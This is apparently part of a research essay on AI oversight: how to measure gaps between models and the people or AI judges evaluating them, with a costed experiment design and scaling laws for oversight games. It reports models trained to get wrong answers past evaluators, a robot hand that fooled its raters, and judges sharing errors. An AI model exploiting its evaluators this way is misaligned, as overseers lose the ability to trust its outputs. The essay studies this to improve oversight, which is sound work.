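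*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reports the opposite. Jaffe and Sherburn gave people and models eight research problems from AI development, with up to 120 hours for each attempt and 40 hours of computing on a high-end chip. A separate AI agent wrote all the code, so the study compared only how well people and models chose experiments and interpreted the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, beat the best expert attempts and, by their measure, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The experts had good conditions, since Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours studying the field before they began.

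So we can no longer assume that people win whenever they have enough time. The two studies also used different people. Liu, Mang and colleagues compared agents with the top ten entrants in a large public contest, while Jaffe and Sherburn used the best of at least two experts on each problem. The tasks in *TasteVal* also give quick feedback and have results that are easy to check, and Jaffe and Sherburn say this may exaggerate models' progress.

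A model's accuracy also depends on the conditions it works under. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents engineering tasks with limits of 4 to 18 hours, then repeated them with limits as short as 1/128 of the original. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Claude Fable 5.2 when time was short, but Fable led by 54.6% to 44.2% at the full limit. Strictly, $A_m(t)$ should therefore include a condition too, and anyone reporting a solving gap should state how much time and computing each side had.

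Evaluators usually work at the short end of these curves. In *VeriWeb* (2025), a benchmark of long web research tasks, people given 12 minutes per task, about as long as many of the AI agents took, completed none. People without that limit had supplied all of the benchmark's correct answers. Human accuracy on these tasks is therefore zero with the limit and close to 100% without it, although the second figure is high partly because those people's answers define what counts as correct. Someone who reviews an agent's report in 12 minutes is in much the same position as the first group, except that they can read the report.

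### What makes a comparison fair

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies to AI a basic distinction that psychologists use to compare minds working under different constraints. *Competence* is what a system knows or can do in principle, and *performance* is what it does in a particular test. Babies, for example, stare longer at an object that floats than at one that rests on a surface. They apparently expect things to fall, and drop their toys only because they lack the motor control to hold on.

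Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons fairer: put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or give each side a version of the task that suits it. Each can shrink an apparent difference. For example, image-recognition systems confidently label some noise patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle, while people see only a meaningless pattern. But the systems must pick a label from a fixed list, and when Zhou and Firestone made people do the same, people tended to agree with the machine. In another experiment, researchers altered a picture of a cat to fool several vision systems that had a simulated human retina. People who saw the picture briefly also took it for a dog.

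Unequal conditions can also make people look better than they are. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) discusses an experiment in which people beat language models at handling deeply nested sentences. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models received only the test. When another researcher put a few examples in the models' prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

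Situational weakness is a limit on performance in Firestone's sense, while domain weakness is a lack of competence. A comparison of human and machine minds should exclude situational weakness, but a measurement of oversight should include it, because RLHF trains a model on the verdict an evaluator gave after three minutes, not the one they could have given after an hour. A fair test of what people can do would therefore overestimate what a company's evaluators will catch. It is useful to measure evaluators under both fair test conditions and their usual working conditions, because the difference estimates how much better conditions could improve their judgments.

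Readers need to know the conditions under which people and models were compared. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, called for rigour in comparisons of people with machine learning systems. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models have dangerous chemical or biological knowledge. Under this standard, a developer who compares a model with people should describe who the people were, how they were recruited, how their test differed from the model's, and how the developer got them to perform, including the time, resources and incentives they had. McCaslin and colleagues cite work by Wei and colleagues on reports that claim a model is "above human average" without defining how expert those humans were.

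Developers had not been meeting this standard. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three reports on leading models from spring 2025 against STREAM and found noticeable gaps.

STREAM concerns people who take the same test as a model. Studies of evaluators would also need to report how many outputs each person had already judged that day, what share of the outputs was wrong, and which version of the model had produced them.

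### Measuring again after training

The version matters because training can change the mix of a model's errors, as in the example of plain and polished answers, and a false acceptance rate is an average over that mix. If a share $q_i$ of the errors is of kind $i$, and the evaluator accepts a share $F_i$ of those, then

$$F = \sum_i q_i F_i$$

Suppose that 98% of a model's errors are obvious and the evaluator accepts 20% of them, while the remaining 2% are subtle and the evaluator accepts 90%. Overall, the evaluator accepts 21.4% of the errors. If subtle errors make up 60% of the total after training, the rate rises to 62%.

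A larger sample of ordinary outputs would estimate the 21.4% more precisely but would not predict the 62%. Among 100 wrong answers from before training, only about two would be of the subtle kind, too few to show that the evaluator nearly always misses them. Most of the sample would be errors that training will soon make rare.

*OWE-Bench* offers a parallel that involves no human evaluators. Its agents could test their work on some cases during development, but their final score came from hidden cases. On average, they scored 18 points lower on the hidden cases than on the visible ones, and overestimated their hidden scores by 21 points. Work tuned against a particular set of checks tends to look better on those checks than it is. The same should apply to an evaluator's habitual checks, such as the simple tests that Wen and colleagues' programmers ran.

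So researchers have to measure $F$ again on the trained model's outputs after each major round of training. In Wen and colleagues' three setups, $F$ rose by 18 to 24 points. A company could also train a separate model to get wrong answers past its evaluators, as Kirchner and colleagues trained sneaky provers against a verifier, and treat the resulting rate as a pessimistic estimate of $F$.

### An experiment and its cost

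Pang and colleagues varied the time readers had, but not the model. Wen and colleagues compared outputs from before and after training, but with one time limit for each task. Shaw and Nave varied time and pay in separate groups, with an assistant whose errors they had written in advance. An experiment that varied time and pay and compared outputs from before and after training could show which conditions make an evaluator vulnerable to a trained model.

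A small version could vary three things:

- Time: three minutes or 30 minutes per output.
- Pay: a flat rate or a bonus for correct verdicts.
- Information: the model's answer alone, or the answer with the source material.

That makes eight conditions. Each needs outputs from before and after training, so one type of task has 16 cells. With 100 wrong outputs per cell, the margin of error on a false acceptance rate near 50% is about ten points either way. Adding 100 correct outputs per cell to measure $T$ brings the total to 3,200 verdicts.

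The same people should work in every cell, so that differences between groups of people aren't mistaken for differences between conditions. Forty evaluators could each give 80 verdicts, five per cell. Nobody should judge the same output twice, since they might remember it, so each of the 400 outputs would go to eight different people, one for each condition. If the outputs come in random order, the researchers can measure the effect of workload without adding cells, by comparing verdicts from early and late in each session.

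| Design, with pay of $20 an hour | Verdicts | Hours | Pay before bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task type, 16 cells | 3,200 | 880 | $17,600 |
| Three task types, 48 cells | 9,600 | 2,640 | $52,800 |
| One task type, with only 5% of outputs wrong | 32,000 | 8,800 | $176,000 |

For the last row, an evaluator would have to read 2,000 outputs in a cell to see 100 wrong ones. But this row is the most realistic for a good model, because people judge differently when errors are rare.

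Gold labels can cost more than the verdicts. If an expert at $100 an hour spends an hour on each of the 400 outputs, labelling costs $40,000 for each type of task. Good automatic tests remove most of this expense for programs, which is one reason researchers so often study code. Measuring the effect of missing domain knowledge would require a second group of evaluators who work in the field. Repeating the 16 cells with this group, also at $100 an hour, would cost another $88,000.

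A cheaper design starts from a company's usual conditions, say three minutes, flat pay and no source material, then changes one at a time and finally all three together. For each type of task, this takes ten cells, 460 hours and about $9,200, plus the same gold labels. It would miss the effects of some combinations, such as a bonus that works only when people also have time to earn it.

The most informative result would be how much the effect of training depends on the time limit. Suppose training raises the false acceptance rate by 24 points when evaluators have three minutes, but by only five points when they have 30 minutes. People could then catch most of the model's new errors with more time, and a longer limit would be worth paying for. If the rate rises by 24 points under both limits, time pressure is probably not the main problem, and the company should look at what its evaluators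 know or can see. Even with all 16 cells, the margin of error on this comparison would be at least ten points, so the experiment could detect a large effect but might miss a small one.

The design also has to specify which verdicts the model trained on. A model trained on three-minute verdicts may have learned to make errors that take longer than three minutes to find. Giving evaluators 30 minutes with its outputs shows whether they can catch those errors, but not what the model would have learned if evaluators had spent 30 minutes on every training verdict. To find that out, researchers would have to train a separate model on the verdicts from each condition, for eight training runs instead of one.

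## Whether one overall measure is still useful

Sixteen cells and eight training runs would cover one type of task. A chatbot handles thousands of types, and a new model often arrives before anyone has finished testing the last one. Companies can't measure every task and condition, so they need some way to estimate what will happen in the ones they haven't tested.

An overall capability gap provides such an estimate, and theorists already use it. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) analyses how a weaker judge can supervise stronger models, and assumes that the accuracy of both the judge and the models rises with a single capability number.

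That assumption only works if a model's skill at one task is related to its skill at others, which tends to be true. The research group Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The median was still 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

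Researchers can also forecast an overall measure. A single benchmark stops being informative once models score near the top, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models and benchmarks on a shared scale, so researchers can follow progress from one test to the next and notice when it speeds up. Epoch AI publishes an index of this kind and converts its values back into expected scores on each benchmark. A false acceptance rate is much harder to extrapolate because it is specific to a particular model, task and set of evaluators.

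Perhaps the best argument for an overall measure is that the overall gap between a model and its evaluator may predict roughly how many of the evaluator's local weaknesses the model can exploit, even if it can't predict which ones. A more capable model knows more subjects, writes more fluently and can better guess what a reader will check. It may therefore find ways past an evaluator that a weaker model would find only after long training against that evaluator, as the beginner-level Go program did with KataGo.

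### Two ratings for each model

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tested how well general ability predicts success at oversight. They had language models play games between an overseer and a system that tries to defeat oversight. In each game, every model received two Elo ratings, the kind that chess players have, with one for each role. If the overseer's rating is $E_G$ and the other system's is $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

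$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give an even chance, and an overseer who is 400 points behind wins one game in eleven.

For general ability, $g$, they used each model's rating on Chatbot Arena. They then described how a game rating depends on general ability with a line that is flat at both ends:

$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & \text{if } g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha\,(g - g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & \text{if } g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

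Below $g_1$, a player is too weak for differences in general ability to matter. For example, a toddler who is bright for their age still loses every game of chess. Above $g_2$, a player has mastered the game and more ability doesn't help, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw. Between $g_1$ and $g_2$, each point of general ability adds $\alpha$ points to the game rating.

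A counting game shows all three parts of the line. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who brings the total to 1, 6, 11 and 16 can't lose, because whatever the opponent adds, the player can add enough to make the two moves total five. Engels and colleagues had models write programs to play the game. Ratings were roughly flat among the weakest models, then rose with general ability, and levelled off once models had found the winning strategy. When two programs both play perfectly, the one that moves first wins, however much the models that wrote them differ in general ability.

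The slope $\alpha$ can differ between the two roles, and this limits what an overall gap can predict. Suppose both roles start at a game rating of 1,000, and ratings begin to rise at a general rating of 1,100. An overseer at 1,200 faces a system at 1,400. If the overseer gains half a point per general point and the system gains a whole one, their game ratings are 1,050 and 1,300. The overseer's chance of winning is then

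$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{250/400}} \approx 19\%$$

Other slopes give very different results, as do the same slopes when both sides are 100 general points stronger.

| Overseer's slope | Other system's slope | Overseer wins, 1,200 against 1,400 | Overseer wins, 1,300 against 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 19% | 15% |
| 1 | 1 | 24% | 24% |
| 1 | 0 | 64% | 76% |

The general gap is 200 points throughout, yet the overseer's chance ranges from 15% to 76%.

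These slopes are invented, but the bottom row resembles what Engels and colleagues found for debate. Two models argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and a third judged the transcript without seeing any source text. On questions that invite common misconceptions, models with greater general ability earned higher ratings as judges but about the same ratings as debaters. The pattern was similar for questions about stories and for logic puzzles, but on a set of yes-or-no questions, ratings in both roles stayed mostly flat as general ability rose.

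The flat line for debaters is evidence against the idea that a stronger model is always better at finding a judge's weak spots. The line may be flat only for debate, where a stronger debater presumably also faced a stronger opponent. A favourable slope doesn't guarantee good oversight. At a general gap of 400 points, and with the option of a chain of overseers of intermediate strength, the fitted curves give debate a success rate of 51.7%, compared with 50% for a judge who tosses a coin.

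All the overseers were language models, so the results don't show the effects of fatigue or of paying evaluators the same for careless verdicts as for careful ones. A person's general ability is much the same in the first and last hours of a shift, so a formula based only on general ability would predict the same performance in both. Describing human evaluators would require measuring a separate curve for each working condition.

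Another difficulty is that Chatbot Arena ratings come from users' votes, so a model can raise its measured general ability by becoming more persuasive. Engels and colleagues suspect that some weaker models did not fit the expected line in the counting game because the ratings partly reflect how well models suit people's preferences.

### How much one factor explains

Researchers usually measure how general models' abilities are by how much of the variation between models a single weighted sum of test scores can capture. This share has been high in most recent work. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, put it at 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found 79.4% for 96 model versions on twelve. The share was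 only about half in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, whose data also covered video and computer use. Krakauer gives a typical range of 40–60% for people taking cognitive tests.

Part of the general factor reflects the passage of time. A model from 2019 does worse than one from 2025 on almost any test, so abilities look closely linked in a sample that includes both. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu found a fall from 74.5% to 59.6% on a slightly different measure, the share of the variation that benchmarks have in common, though the margin of error was wide enough to include no fall.

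The factor may also be weakening as developers specialise. Krakauer found that, on four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 on, when developers began training models to reason at length. The later group had only four models, so this is only weak evidence.

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the correlation. One underlying ability may improve everything at once, or developers may pay to improve many unrelated abilities at the same time because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case. But if developers are paying for each ability separately, one that nobody pays for could fall behind without any visible sign in the overall index. Epoch AI found a little evidence for this in a second, weaker pattern it named "Claudiness" after Anthropic's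 models, which were unusually good at agentic tasks but less good at vision and advanced mathematics than expected for their general level.

A single number is still a strong predictor of how a model will do on a new test. Zhu hid each of four work-related benchmarks in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A plain average explained 77% of the variation, and a method with three factors explained 81%. (The advantage of several factors disappeared with some other statistical methods, which predicted less well overall.)

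A single overall measure is less reliable for close comparisons. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 open models and found a strong general factor, but they call a purely one-dimensional account "untenable". After they adjusted for differences in how people had built and submitted the models, about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% kept its place.

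The factor also explains less of the variation in tests that don't measure capability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) examined 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that one factor explained 47% of the variation, while three explained 77%. A model's truthfulness was almost unrelated to how strictly it refused harmful requests. A company can't assume that a capability index shows whether a model will mislead its evaluators.

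All of these figures compare models with one another and leave out evaluators. They measure how well models solve problems or behave, not how well anyone judges the results. They also provide little information about the effect of evaluation conditions, because a benchmark tries to keep conditions the same for every test-taker. Even if one factor explained all the variation between models, an evaluator could still accept twice as many wrong answers at the end of a shift as at the start.

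*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that equal steps on such an index needn't be equal steps in ability, because the spacing depends on the statistical model behind it. A ten-point lead therefore doesn't correspond to any particular false acceptance rate. Somebody has to measure how the two relate on real verdicts, and Wen and colleagues found that training can change that relationship even when the AI's accuracy barely moves.

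### Is a local weakness anything more than being fooled?

Local measures can make claims about capability gaps untestable. One such claim is that a system can exploit an evaluator only if the system is more capable. The robot hand looks like a counterexample, since it fooled evaluators who were far more capable than it was. A defender of the claim can reply that they were weaker locally, at judging depth through one camera. But if the only evidence for this is that the robot fooled them, then any fooled evaluator can be counted as locally weaker. No experiment could contradict the claim, and it wouldn't help anyone predict which evaluators will be fooled.

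Researchers could measure the gap between evaluators and the model independently and in advance. Before training the model, they would test how well several groups of evaluators judge its outputs. They would also write down which groups they expect the trained model to fool more often, and by how much. After training, the same groups would judge new outputs. If the groups that judged well at the start became just as easy to fool as the others, the prediction would have failed.

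In a study of benchmarks, Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before collecting the data, and kept each benchmark's scores out of the calculation that predicted them. One hypothesis was that adjusting for release date would cut the general factor's share by at least 15 points. The share fell by 14.9 points, so Zhu reported that the hypothesis had failed.

For evaluators, the reply works for some versions of the claim but not others. If "gap" means the solving gap (how much more often the model gets the right answer than the evaluator working alone), the claim is no longer true by definition, but it is false. Shaw and Nave's participants, when given bonuses and feedback, outscored the assistant on the puzzles but still followed most of its wrong advice. If "gap" means poor judging ability, the claim is trivial again, because a system can't gain approval through an evaluator's errors if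 the evaluator never makes any.

A claim about degree is more promising: the worse evaluators are at judging certain outputs before training, the more of those outputs a trained model will get past them. This could turn out to be wrong. The prediction has to be about particular kinds of error, because training favours the kinds that evaluators miss most, as in the example of plain and polished answers. A single average would therefore be a poor test of it.

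Wen and colleagues came close to testing whether a weakness measured in advance predicts what ordinary training will exploit. In a pilot for their study of programmers, they found that people relied on a few simple tests, and training later produced wrong programs that passed such tests. But they had built the reward around the pilot's findings, so their result shows only that training will exploit a known weakness when the reward is designed around it.

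Some of the errors that matter may also be too rare to measure beforehand. Researchers can train a second model to search for them, but the more closely this trial run copies the real training, the less independent the measurement is. At the extreme, researchers could predict only that whatever fooled people in the trial run will fool them again. That would be disappointing as a theory, but the trial run would still be a useful safety test because, like a crash test, it happens before anyone uses the real system.

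Measuring an evaluator's local weakness in advance makes it a real quantity that can support predictions. Measuring it does not show that exploitation requires a gap between the evaluator and the AI system, and arguments about AI risk are stronger without that claim.

### What follows for arguments about risk

A system can learn to exploit its evaluators long before it overtakes them in overall ability, as the robot hand did in 2017, because they may be weak at the particular task of judging its work. A company therefore can't infer that its oversight works from the fact that its staff are better than its model at most things. Some arguments about AI risk tie the loss of oversight to the moment when systems become more capable than people, and treat the overall gap as a measure of how much time is left. But people may lose the ability to check a system's work before that moment.

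Evaluators' weakness in one setting also doesn't show that oversight fails everywhere. Wen and colleagues gave readers only three minutes to check an answer about a story, but most people who have time to read such a story in full can answer questions about it correctly. If more time, better pay or a specialist would have prevented a failure, it shows only that one arrangement for oversight failed. Evidence of a general failure would have to include outputs that get past the best evaluators even under good conditions. The errors that Saunders and colleagues' unhurried evaluators missed are closer to that kind of evidence, although people found more flaws with the help of a model's critiques.

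Experiments with generous conditions are the right evidence for what errors people could catch, while experiments that copy a company's ordinary working day are the right evidence for what errors they will catch. A failure in a rushed experiment therefore doesn't show that people could never have caught the error.

### Who pays for the repair?

A repair protects people only if somebody pays for it, and companies often don't, which weakens this more hopeful reading. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. More computing power makes automation cheaper, while verification still depends on human time and experience. In their model, firms verify a task only when checking costs less than the most they would pay for safety, and some tasks become cheap to automate but remain too expensive to check.

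For instance, suppose 5% of a system's answers are wrong and an expert can catch every error with a 15-minute check that costs $25. If each error costs the company $200, a check saves it $10 on average, so the company skips it. If each error also does $1,800 of harm to other people, a check prevents $100 of harm on average, four times what it costs, but the company still loses money by checking. Catalini and colleagues call unverified deployment "privately rational" in such cases, and recommend liability rules that would make companies bear more of the harm.

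Their paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how often companies make this choice. But some of the evidence on workload fits their theory. For example, people reviewed a falling share of changes at the software company that He and colleagues studied.

The answer is weaker for training than for everyday use. In training, a reward model uses what it learned from each human judgement to score many outputs, so spending ten times as much on each judgement may add little to the total cost. When a person approves a coding agent's commands, each approval covers only one command. Expensive repairs are therefore easiest to afford in training, where the errors evaluators miss can also do the most lasting damage.

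Companies can also fix the problem more cheaply by having another model do the checking. This can work well, as Anthropic's automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. But a model with a high overall score may still misjudge some other models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a smaller Qwen model right on 71% of questions and a Llama model right on 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

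Adding judges helps less than it seems to. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges were only about as useful as 2.2 independent ones, because they tended to make the same mistakes. All nine were wrong on about 5% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were unrelated. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. An overall index would show both the model and its judge improving but would miss the errors they share.

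The overall measure is most useful for judging how long a company can keep improving its evaluation by replacing laypeople with specialists. This works only while some specialist is better than the model or can at least recognise its mistakes. When a model is ahead of the average person but behind specialists in most fields, a company can often catch missed errors by paying for a specialist. As the model overtakes the specialists in one field after another, there are fewer people to hire, and more of the checking has to rely on automatic tests, critiques by other models, or tasks where a right answer is easy to recognise once someone has produced it. A company can treat a rise in the overall measure as a warning to prepare for this, but it still has to test its evaluators to find out where hiring specialists has already stopped working.
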